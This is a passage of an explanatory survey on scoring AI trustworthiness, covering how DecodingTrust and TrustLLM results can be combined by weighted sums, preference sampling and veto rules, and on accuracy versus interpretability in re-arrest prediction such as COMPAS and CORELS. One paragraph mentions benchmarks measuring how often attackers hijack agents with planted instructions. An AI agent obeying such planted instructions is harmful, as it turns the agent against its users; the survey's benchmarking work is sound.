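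| Out-of-distribution robustness | 87.6 | 73.6 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | 77.9 | 81.3 | 55.5 | 58.0 |
| Privacy | 66.1 | 70.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
| Machine ethics | 76.6 | 86.4 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| Fairness | 63.7 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 85.5 |

*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed eight principles: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It scored models on only the first six. According to the review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), the benchmark used more than 30 datasets to test 16 models.

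Accuracy is the only one of the four qualities that TrustLLM or DecodingTrust comes close to scoring. TrustLLM scores truthfulness, which is similar. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives its definition as the accurate representation of information, facts and results. DecodingTrust has no score for accuracy on ordinary questions, although its robustness scores consist largely of accuracy rates under difficult conditions. Neither benchmark scores transparency or usability, so a model could top either ranking even if nobody understood how it works or could get anything done with it. The closest measure to coherence is adversarial robustness, which tests the model on altered versions of a text but is scored on whether the answers are right, not whether they agree. HELM, an earlier benchmark, does include accuracy and calibration. *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) lists HELM's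 other five metrics as robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, so it also lacks scores for transparency, coherence and usability.

These scores are now of historical interest. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) uses GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as its examples of advanced models. The dimensions have lasted longer. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) assessed language models on TrustLLM's six dimensions again, and *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of a workshop series on trustworthy language technology, still discusses both benchmarks but describes them as snapshots in time.

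Much recent testing concerns agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Pu and colleagues describe two benchmarks for them. AgentDojo measures how useful an agent is and how often attackers can hijack it with planted instructions. SEABench tests personal assistants that adapt over a series of tasks, and traces later safety and privacy failures to changes that seemed useful at the time. Pu and colleagues also reviewed studies of systems that revise their own methods of improvement, and found evidence of better capability more often than evidence that also covered safety constraints and human control. There doesn't seem to be an agreed successor that scores everything at once. The older results are still useful for studying how to combine scores, because they are public and no model leads on every dimension.

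### Each dimension is already an average

Wang and colleagues had already averaged many results to get their eight scores. GPT-4's toxicity score of 41, for example, is the average of about 76 with harmless background instructions and about 6 with instructions designed to provoke abuse. Llama 2 scored about 80 in both conditions, so almost all of its 39-point lead comes from the hostile instructions. A company that writes the background instructions and can stop users from changing them might reasonably regard the two models as nearly equal on toxicity.

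The fairness score has a more serious problem. It measures the gap between groups in how often the model makes a certain prediction, so a model that predicts the same thing for everyone scores 100, however useless its predictions are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a higher fairness score also indicates a lower capacity to predict. Llama 2 and three other small models scored exactly 100 in all three fairness tests, which suggests they may have given nearly everyone the same prediction.

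### Weighted sums

Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, used both benchmarks to study how a user could get from many scores to one choice. Steinle, who works at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, starts from the weighted sum:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈

Here each *x* is a model's score on one dimension, each *w* is the weight of that dimension, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a user gives 20% to each of the three robustness dimensions and 8% to each of the other five. GPT-4's robustness scores add up to 229.5, which contributes 45.9 points. Its other scores add up to 324.4 and contribute 26.0 points, for a total of 71.9. The table compares this result with the results of two other weightings.

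| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each robustness dimension, 8% for each of the rest | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| 30% for toxicity, 10% for each of the rest | 63.6 | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| 12.5% for each dimension | 69.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |

The last row differs from Steinle's published figures, in which Llama 2 scores 77.7. He rounded the equal weights to 13%, so they add up to 104%. This makes every score 4% too high but does not change the order.

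GPT-4's lead in the first row is tiny because the weights are close to a point where the winner changes. Let *r* be the total weight on robustness, split equally among its three dimensions, with the rest split equally among the other five. Llama 2 wins when *r* is below about 49%, GPT-3.5 wins between 49% and 59%, and GPT-4 wins above 59%. The first row uses 60%, so a user who knows these switching points can see that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are nearly tied there, which the ranking alone would not reveal.

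The effect of equal weights depends on how the benchmark's designers divided up the subject. Three of DecodingTrust's eight dimensions measure robustness, so robustness gets 37.5% of the total weight. Merging the three into one would reduce that to a sixth and widen Llama 2's lead over GPT-3.5 from about 2 points to about 6. If the doubtful fairness score is left out instead, Llama 2 loses first place, because its average over the other seven dimensions is 71.1 and GPT-3.5's is 71.7.

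Rescaling the scores before combining them also affects the result. When Steinle compares his method with averaging, he reports an average of 71.5 for Llama 2 instead of 74.7. The lower figure results from first rescaling each dimension so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 100. This changes how much each dimension counts. The eight models' scores for adversarial robustness range only from 44 to 64, so rescaling multiplies every difference there by five, while the toxicity scores are already spread out and change much less. With the robustness-heavy weights, rescaling increases GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 0.1 points to more than 6. The rescaled scores also depend on which models are compared, so adding one very bad model can change the gaps between the good ones.

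### Preference sampling

Users can seldom state exact weights, and Steinle notes that even experts find it hard. His solution, which he calls preference sampling, is to try a great many weightings and count how often each model wins:

1. Draw a set of weights at random.
2. Calculate every model's weighted sum with those weights.
3. Award the draw to the model with the highest sum.
4. Repeat many times. Each model's score is the share of draws that it wins.

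The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The user controls it with one number per dimension. With three dimensions and the numbers 1, 1 and 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely. With 5, 3 and 3, the first dimension gets 5/11 of the weight on average, or about 45%, and the others get about 27% each. Larger numbers in the same proportions, such as 50, 30 and 30, keep the random weights closer to those averages, so a user who is surer of her priorities can choose larger numbers.

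When every dimension had the same number, Llama 2 won 56.3% of the draws on DecodingTrust, and GPT-4 won 44.8% on TrustLLM. A modest change on TrustLLM, raising the number for privacy from 1 to 2 and so its average weight from 17% to 29%, made Llama 2 the most frequent winner, with 44.0% of the draws. With privacy at 10, Llama 2 won 99.3%.

Steinle considers these shares easier to interpret than averages, because a score of 44% always means that the model came first in 44% of the draws. But it is easy to mistake a share for the probability that a model is trustworthy. Llama 2's score of 99.3% means that it came first under nearly all the weights drawn from a distribution the user chose. The score also depends on which models are compared, so an untrustworthy model could come first in every draw if the others were worse.

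Counting only first places also loses information, because a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20 and a model that is always a close second gets no credit. In the TrustLLM results, using averages throughout put Ernie second of 21 models with 75.1 and Open Assistant 17th with 40.9. With preference sampling throughout, Open Assistant won 9.8% of the draws and Ernie won none. Part of the reason is that Steinle applied the method twice, first to combine the detailed results within each dimension and then to combine the dimensions. Ernie's safety score was 69.3 when he averaged the detailed results, but it won only 10.7% of the draws within safety, and the second round used this lower figure. If the dimension scores are averages, Ernie does win for some users. For example, a user who cares only about safety and privacy, and equally about both, would give Ernie 72.7 and the next model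 71.2.

Steinle recognises that models that finish a close second deserve more credit and suggests further research on this. He also points out that similar models can take wins from each other, much as similar candidates split the vote. GPT-3.5 may have taken wins from GPT-4 on DecodingTrust. A model's score can therefore fall just because a company releases a similar one.

### Models that no weights can select

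Steinle mainly compares his method with one that keeps every Pareto optimal model, meaning every model that no other dominates. This can leave many models to choose from. On DecodingTrust it kept seven of the eight models, removing only Alpaca. On TrustLLM it kept 11 of 21 when he averaged the detailed results within each dimension, 12 when he used preference sampling within each dimension, and all 21 when he used the Pareto test both within and across dimensions.

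Preference sampling was much more selective than Pareto optimality. Even with up to 100 million draws, only four of the seven Pareto optimal models on DecodingTrust ever won, and only five of the 11 on TrustLLM. The TrustLLM comparison is slightly inexact because the winners seem to come from the version with 12. Steinle concludes that Pareto optimality is a poor test of trustworthiness because it admits models that hardly any user would choose. He finds the small number of winners somewhat surprising because he believes the set of winners converges to the Pareto optimal set as the number of draws grows.

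That belief is false in general, as three invented models with two scores each can show:

- P scores (1, 0);
- Q scores (0, 1);
- R scores (0.4, 0.4).

All three are Pareto optimal, because P and Q each score 0 on a dimension where R scores 0.4. If the first dimension has a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, P gets *w*, Q gets 1 − *w*, and R gets 0.4 whatever the weights are. Since *w* and 1 − *w* add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so either P or Q always beats R, however many draws are made. If R scored (0.6, 0.6), it would win whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6.

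In general, a weighted sum can never rank a model first if some weighted average of other models' scores is higher on every dimension. The average of P's and Q's scores is (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than R's score on both dimensions. This rules R out, even though the average isn't itself a model anyone could choose.

On DecodingTrust, Vicuna is Pareto optimal because it beats Llama 2 on adversarial robustness and both GPT models on privacy and fairness. But no weighted average of the scores can rank it first, because the mean of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's scores is higher than Vicuna's score on all eight dimensions, by margins from 1.7 points on adversarial robustness to 35.5 on toxicity.

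Some other models probably failed to win only because very few combinations of weights favor them. RedPajama, a small model, wins if fairness gets 70% of the weight and adversarial demonstrations get 30%, scoring 87.6 against 87.5 for its nearest rival. Almost any weight on toxicity would put it behind, so a random draw will almost never produce weights that let it win. On the eight published scores, Vicuna is the only one of the seven Pareto optimal models that can't win under any weights, so two models that could win apparently never did in the random draws.

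Steinle would not call a model trustworthy if it never wins. This is sensible for models like RedPajama, since hardly anyone has preferences that would rank them first, but it is harder to defend for models like R. If the two scores stand for accuracy and usability, P is accurate but nobody can use it, and Q is easy to use but always wrong, so R is the only one a hospital could use. A weighted sum doesn't rank R first because it lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on the other.

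### Rules that punish a weak dimension

Two common alternatives, the geometric mean and the minimum, make it harder for high scores to offset low ones. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. It falls sharply when one score is low and becomes zero if any score is zero. The minimum is the lowest of the four scores. The table shows the results of both rules, and of a weighted mean with equal weights, for three more invented models.

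| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 90 | 70 |
| Transparency | 95 | 80 | 65 |
| Coherence | 90 | 75 | 65 |
| Usability | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Weighted mean | **75.0** | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Geometric mean | 63.5 | **70.2** | 64.9 |
| Minimum | 20 | 45 | **60** |

Each rule ranks a different model first from the same scores. D has the highest mean because its high scores elsewhere offset its low usability score. If D's usability fell from 20 to 0, its mean would still be 70, ahead of F, while its geometric mean and minimum would both be 0. The minimum has the opposite fault of ignoring every score except the worst, so a model with scores of 100, 100, 100 and 59 would lose to F. On the DecodingTrust scores, GPT-3.5 ranks first by the minimum, with a lowest score of 47, while Llama 2 ranks first with equal weights and GPT-4 with the robustness-heavy weights.

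In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues combine a geometric mean with a veto in their FRIES score, named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. They adapted it from a method that engineers use to rate possible faults in a product. For each of the five aspects, an assessor picks one to three risks and rates each from 0 to 10 on how unlikely it is, how harmless it would be and how likely someone would be to detect it. The score for a risk is the cube root of the product of its three ratings. An ordinary average then combines the risk scores within each aspect, and a weighted mean combines the aspect scores. A strong aspect can therefore make up for a weak one, unless the veto applies.

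The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* gives the example of a model that selects job applicants. Its safety risk, a problem with access to the model, has ratings of 7, 4 and 6, whose geometric mean is about 5.5. With equal weights, the five aspects produce a total of 6.1. (The published total is 6.24, with unstated weights.) An assessor who considered the harm unacceptable would change the 4 to a 0. Both the paper and the institute's article describe this as condemning the whole model, which would make the total 0. The algorithm printed in the paper sets only the safety aspect to 0, which would lower the total from 6.1 to 5.0.

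A rating of 10 is meant to raise the whole aspect to 10. This makes sense for a risk that can't occur, but it would also give a 10 to a severe and likely fault that someone was certain to detect.

Rutinowski and colleagues had ten machine learning researchers and users score three models and three datasets. One of the datasets, DukeMTMC, contains video of people recorded without their knowledge on a university campus, and its makers had withdrawn it. Its average score was 3.12. Some raters gave it a total of 0, which suggests that the software applied the veto to the whole score, but two gave it a 5. Safety ratings for YOLO, an object detection model, covered nearly the whole scale. Participants also said it was hard to tell a 4 from a 5. Because the ratings are so uncertain, the choice of raters may matter more than the choice of formula.

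### Weighing combinations of properties

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate method from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and cars. Assessors arrange the relevant properties in a tree, choose a measurement for each, convert the measurements to a common scale and then combine them. Unlike the two language-model benchmarks, the tree has a branch for the system's interaction with people, which includes usability, explainability and interpretability.

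The third step handles the scale problem better than stretching does. A score of 0 means the property is absent and 1 means the stakeholder is fully satisfied, so the scale reflects what the stakeholder needs and doesn't shift when someone adds a weak model to the comparison. But assessors have to ask people how satisfied they would be with, say, 80% or 90% accuracy.

Mattioli and colleagues object to using a weighted sum for the last step because it treats the criteria as independent. An extra point of usability adds the same amount whether or not the model is accurate, although ease of use is worth little if the answers are wrong. They suggest the Choquet integral, which also gives weights to combinations of criteria. With two criteria, it equals the lower score times the weight of both criteria together, plus the difference between the scores times the weight of the higher-scoring criterion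 alone.

Suppose each criterion alone has a weight of 0.3 and the two together have a weight of 1. P scores 1 and 0, so it gets 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and so does Q. R gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and ranks first. The Choquet integral can therefore rank a balanced model first when no weighted sum could.

This method requires more judgments. Eight dimensions have 254 combinations to weigh, not counting the empty one and the full set, and a user who struggles to give eight weights will hardly manage 254. In practice, assessors would have to weigh only a few important combinations. Confiance.ai had not finished this step in 2023, so the paper does not show how well the method works on a real system.

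### The argument over single scores

Because of these difficulties, some researchers doubt that one number can convey much about trustworthiness. Mattioli and colleagues point out that measuring something, in the strict sense, means comparing it with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a ruler does with length, and that trustworthiness has no such reference. They still think assessors can put its components on scales and combine them.

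Smith, of Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly in *Letting Go of the Numbers* that an accuracy score reveals little about whether a system fits its users' needs, and that numbers in general don't usually show what has gone wrong for a user or how to fix it. Developers also need to find out from the people who use a system, and from those it affects, whether they find it helpful and what they understand of its limits. Bean and colleagues, for example, learned where their participants went wrong by reading the conversations.

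A combined score also hides differences between models, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* warned. Two models can both average 70 even if one scores 70 on everything and the other scores zero for privacy, with higher scores elsewhere. Publishing the separate scores would show the difference.

The reply is that a buyer, such as a hospital, must still choose one model even when each has eight separate scores, and that choice in effect treats some strengths as more important than others. If the hospital picks GPT-4 over Llama 2, it accepts lower scores for privacy and toxicity in exchange for greater robustness. It makes this judgment even if nobody writes down the weights, but the judgment is then harder to challenge. Steinle makes a similar complaint about researchers who present a new system as the best overall because it leads on one property, and call its weaknesses elsewhere acceptable without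 saying how much each property should count.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Smith proposes to give up only "some of" the numbers, and a weighted sum can be useful alongside other information. The objection holds against a published league table with one score per model, because its compilers cannot know what each reader needs. It is much weaker when a buyer calculates a score for a particular use and can still see the separate results.

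A buyer can also set minimum requirements before weighing anything, as the EU's expert group did for human dignity. Pu and colleagues recommend such a rule for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Every mandatory requirement must hold at each scheduled check, and evaluators should report each one alongside any overall measure of usefulness. A system that leaks confidential data in one intermediate version fails, even if its first and last versions were sound.

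Someone has to choose the thresholds for minimum requirements, and a model that scores 49 fails a threshold of 50 while a nearly identical one with 51 passes. Such requirements can also eliminate every candidate. For example, none of the eight DecodingTrust models scores at least 50 on all eight dimensions. But requirements on only a few dimensions can narrow the choice considerably. If a buyer needs at least 60 for both privacy and machine ethics, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 qualify, and the choice between them depends on whether robustness deserves more than about 59% of the weight.

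## Accuracy against interpretability in predicting re-arrest

Fazelpour warned against assuming that an interpretable model must be less accurate. The best-known test of that assumption involves the computed risk scores that American judges consult when they decide on bail and parole. One widely used score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It rates a defendant's risk of re-arrest from 1 to 10 using more than 130 items, some from a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether a parent ever went to prison. The company keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were biased against black defendants, but outsiders could not check this against the formula.

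### Three rules that match COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's data to find out whether a model that anyone can read would predict re-arrest equally well. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

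With *λ* set to 0.005 for these data, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least half a percent of the training cases. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best score that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If that score is worse than the score of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When no unfinished lists remain, the best complete list is provably optimal for the training data and the candidate rules.

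One of the resulting lists reads:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. The resulting rule lists varied only slightly. Most had an age band of 21 to 22 in the second rule, and some had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25. Their average accuracy was 66.5%, against 66.0% for COMPAS when a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of re-arrest. Both figures varied by nearly two points from one test to the next, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. On accuracy and interpretability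 alone, the rule list is better than COMPAS, because it is about as accurate and much easier to follow.

This result has limits. Both methods were wrong about one person in three, which suggests that the data contain little that any model could use. CORELS also learned from people in the same county as those in the test, which may have given it an advantage. Finally, COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it. The comparison is therefore more informative about secrecy than about complexity. Angelino and colleagues provided better evidence on complexity when they ran eight other learning methods, including random forests, on the same data and found no statistically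 significant differences in accuracy.

The rules also helped with the dispute over bias. CORELS left race out of its best lists even when race was available, yet its false alarms, like those of COMPAS, were more common among black defendants. A possible reason is visible in the rules, which count youth and prior offences. Black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had longer records (4.4 crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants). Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the rules fair. But a defence lawyer can see that the rules count youth against her client and object, which is hard to do with a secret formula.

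### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

She objects to added explanations mainly because they cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that always matched the model would be a simpler version of it and could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Even a close match can misrepresent how the model works. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race. Because race is correlated with age and criminal record, such a formula could fit the scores well even if COMPAS did not use race.

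Rudin also describes practical problems with COMPAS. It doesn't consider the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume that it does. Typing errors are another problem, because if clerks make independent mistakes in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. The rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences.

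She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something to people. Interpretability can improve accuracy by exposing faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. This is evidence from only one project, but it is plausible that interpretability would help in the same way wherever the data are messy.

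Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time, and that companies can't easily charge for each use of a rule that fits on a card. She therefore suggests two laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The reporting duty looks easier to enforce, since a ban requires a regulator to decide what counts as equal performance and who has to search for the alternative.

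### The Rashomon set and the price of interpretability

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why an accurate model that people can read might exist. This set contains the models whose error is within a small margin of the best, which are the ones Fazelpour counts as accurate. The term goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman and comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin presents this as a reason to look for a simple model, not as a guarantee that one exists.

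The price of interpretability measures what a developer gives up by insisting on such a model:

price = lowest error of any interpretable model − lowest error of any model

Here is an invented example. Two counties each have 1,000 defendants, divided equally into four groups with these re-arrest rates:

| | Ash County | Birch County |
|---|---|---|
| Young, many prior offences | 80% | 80% |
| Young, few prior offences | 40% | 70% |
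| Older, many prior offences | 70% | 70% |
| Older, few prior offences | 20% | 20% |

Suppose a model counts as interpretable only if it is a single rule about either age or prior offences. In Ash County, the best possible model predicts re-arrest for both groups with many prior offences and for nobody else. Its error rates for the four groups are 20%, 40%, 30% and 20%, or 27.5% overall. The single rule "many prior offences means re-arrest" makes the same predictions, so requiring interpretability does not reduce accuracy there.

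In Birch County, the best model predicts re-arrest for everyone except older people with few prior offences, and its error is 25%. A rule based only on age or only on prior offences can't make the same predictions, and its error is 35%, so using one of these simpler rules raises the error by 10 percentage points.

With a margin of five points, the Rashomon set in Ash County contains the single rule, while the set in Birch County contains only the best model. But if two rules also count as interpretable, requiring an interpretable model in Birch County loses no accuracy, because "if young, predict re-arrest; otherwise, if many prior offences, predict re-arrest" matches the best model. Anyone who reports how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model therefore has to state what counted as interpretable.

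### Why a simpler model can be more accurate

These calculations assume that the developer knows the true re-arrest rates. In practice she has to estimate them from limited data, and then requiring a simple model can raise accuracy on new cases. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) explains this by dividing a trained model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model of the permitted kind. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a different model because the training data are limited.

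Restricting the choice to interpretable models raises the approximation error by the price of interpretability, which may be zero, but it can reduce the estimation error. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about each person give 1,024 possible combinations. A model that makes a separate prediction for every combination, trained on 500 people, will have no data for more than half of them, and for many others it will copy what happened to one person. A list of three rules bases its predictions on much larger groups, so chance affects those predictions less.

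The invented figures below show how the amount of data can reverse the result.

| | Flexible model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 10% | 12% |
| Estimation error, few data | 8% | 3% |
| **Total error, few data** | **18%** | **15%** |
| Estimation error, many data | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Total error, many data** | **11%** | **12.5%** |

The amount of training data needed depends on how flexible the permitted models are. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. With *m* training cases, the estimation error is likely to stay below a bound roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*), so quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the bound. The actual error may be far below this bound, so a simpler model doesn't always help.

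Dziugaite and colleagues ran no experiments, but they explain how some researchers can find that interpretability reduces accuracy while others find that it improves it. They assume that people decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training data. A developer who rejects a trained model because its rules look odd breaks that assumption. They also note that, for some problems, finding a short logical formula is computationally impractical under standard assumptions, although a longer formula with the same predictions is easy to learn. Such searches can still be feasible on moderate amounts of data, since CORELS usually finds the best rule list in seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes.

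### Do people understand the interpretable models better?

Rudin largely assumes that they do. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this together with accuracy. They excluded re-arrest because they wanted problems where they thought it ethical to use a model. Their models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year of school, so that the school could offer tutoring, and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect.

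They assumed that schools and assessors could act on only a quarter of cases. So they measured both overall accuracy and precision in the top quarter, which is how often the model's positive predictions are right among the cases it scores highest. The table shows five of their models. XGBoost and the random forest, which both combine many decision trees, are the black boxes.

| | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
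|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Using an interpretable model lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point for both problems. It did not lower precision for students, but it lowered precision by seven points for houses, where XGBoost scored 0.85 and the best interpretable model 0.78. So whether interpretability reduces accuracy, and by how much, can depend on which kind of accuracy the office needs.

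For the other half of the study, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people working in education and 168 in real estate. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. For both models, they saw an overview that ranked the inputs by importance. With the interpretable model, they also saw its formula or a diagram of the tree. With the black box, they saw either nothing more or a chart from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house, named its most important input and rated how well they understood the model.

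On average, people did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes on either task, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. They were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP in the student task and with SHAP in the housing task. Tree diagrams were especially unhelpful for judging which input mattered most, because many people chose the one at the top or bottom of the tree even though the overview had identified the right one.

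Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. Their evidence that one model can be both is weak. Participants never saw XGBoost, the most accurate model. They saw the random forest, which was only as precise as the better of the interpretable models they were shown (linear regression for students and the decision tree for houses). Participants also spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey, with nothing at stake, and some misunderstood the question about importance. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, add that people in such studies are using the models for the first time, so any confusion may fade with practice.

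The tasks also don't test part of what Rudin wants from interpretability. Someone may correctly guess that COMPAS will give a high score to a young man with a long record, but have no way to notice that a clerk's typing error raised the score. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model is easy to understand just because its type is supposed to be interpretable.

### Recent comparisons on tables of data

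Much of the recent work concerns additive models, which are more flexible than rule lists but still readable. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(prior offences) + …

A reader can plot each *f* as a curve and see, for instance, how much being 20 instead of 40 adds to the score. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes a modern version, the explainable boosting machine, as competitive in accuracy on tabular data. It also points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves, so a developer can choose the model that suits a particular user.

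*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. Their main weakness is that they lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several inputs acting together. The same paper notes that boosted trees such as XGBoost generally beat neural networks on tables, so an interpretable model that only matches a neural network may still be less accurate than boosted trees.

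*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) discusses an older comparison on 16 tasks in drug research. The main transparent method trailed random forests by an average of less than five points in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. That loss is small, but whether it is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods designed to produce very sparse models took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". These rankings are useful for choosing among interpretable methods, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using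 one instead of a black-box model.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general version of the search, called MIMOSA. In MIMOSA, complex methods help to produce a model that must itself be interpretable, whereas developers often train a complex model and then explain it. The interpretable model can be a set of rules, a model that weighs its inputs, or one that compares each case with known examples. The developer then searches the Rashomon set for a model that also meets requirements on fairness, privacy and causality. A fairness requirement might be that approval rates for two groups differ by less than a fixed threshold.

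This applies the idea of setting minimum requirements before weighing anything else. Guidotti and colleagues also warn that the requirements can conflict with each other and with interpretability. They leave extensive testing to future work, so MIMOSA defines the search precisely, but there is not yet evidence that the search usually succeeds.

### Images and language

Rudin's case is weakest where the inputs are pixels or words. The brightness of one pixel, unlike a person's age, means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. No known rule list or scoring sheet recognises tumours or answers questions as well as a large neural network. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage for images. Grote and Buchholz take the objection further, arguing that machine learning offers its largest benefits on this sort of data.

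Rudin's response is to build some interpretability into the neural network. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It adds up the similarities for each species and picks the one with the highest total. These comparisons are the actual basis of the decision, and the networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. According to Grote and Buchholz, a similar network for classifying breast lesions came close to the best accuracy available.

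But such a network is only partly interpretable. A user can see that it matched one throat with another, but she can't follow how the deep network calculated their similarity. Grote and Buchholz observe that the meaning of "interpretability" has changed here, from being simple to reasoning in a way that experts recognise. For language, researchers have instead tried training networks with far fewer internal connections.

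### Does the choice require moral values?

If the price of interpretability is zero, the choice is easy. If it is not, many philosophers think that someone has to make a moral judgement, for example about how many extra wrong diagnoses are acceptable in return for a model that doctors can check. Grote and Buchholz argue that knowledge of the task is often enough. They say that a genuine trade-off must meet two conditions:

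- it is impossible to have both accuracy and interpretability;
- neither option is clearly better for the purpose.

Predicting re-arrest fails the first condition because an equally accurate simple model exists. Grote and Buchholz describe COMPAS as a complex machine learning model, which contradicts Rudin's account but does not affect this point. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fails the second condition because scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses to check by experiment, so for now accuracy matters more than understanding how the model works. A trade-off may also disappear over time if researchers learn to build simpler models from complex ones, though nobody had tried this with AlphaFold when Grote and Buchholz wrote. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict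 with each other.

The argument works for these examples, but moral questions remain. A court that adopts the three rules still has to decide whether to hold a person's youth against him, and how many people it is willing to detain needlessly to prevent one re-arrest. It can't settle either question from the accuracy figures. The argument also relies on a clear purpose, which people may dispute for moral reasons. One judge may want only the best forecast, while another may think defendants have a right to challenge the reasoning.

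Choosing between accuracy and interpretability is hardest when an interpretable model is much less accurate and both properties matter, as in reading medical scans. Grote and Buchholz reply that the model with the best test score may not be the best one in a clinic, which is true but has to be established for each model. They concede that some trade-offs may be impossible to resolve without moral values. They also leave out foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These models learn from so much of the internet that it is hard to tell whether a correct answer reflects ability or memory, so it is unclear how to measure the accuracy a developer would give up.

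## Capability against interpretability in sparse language models

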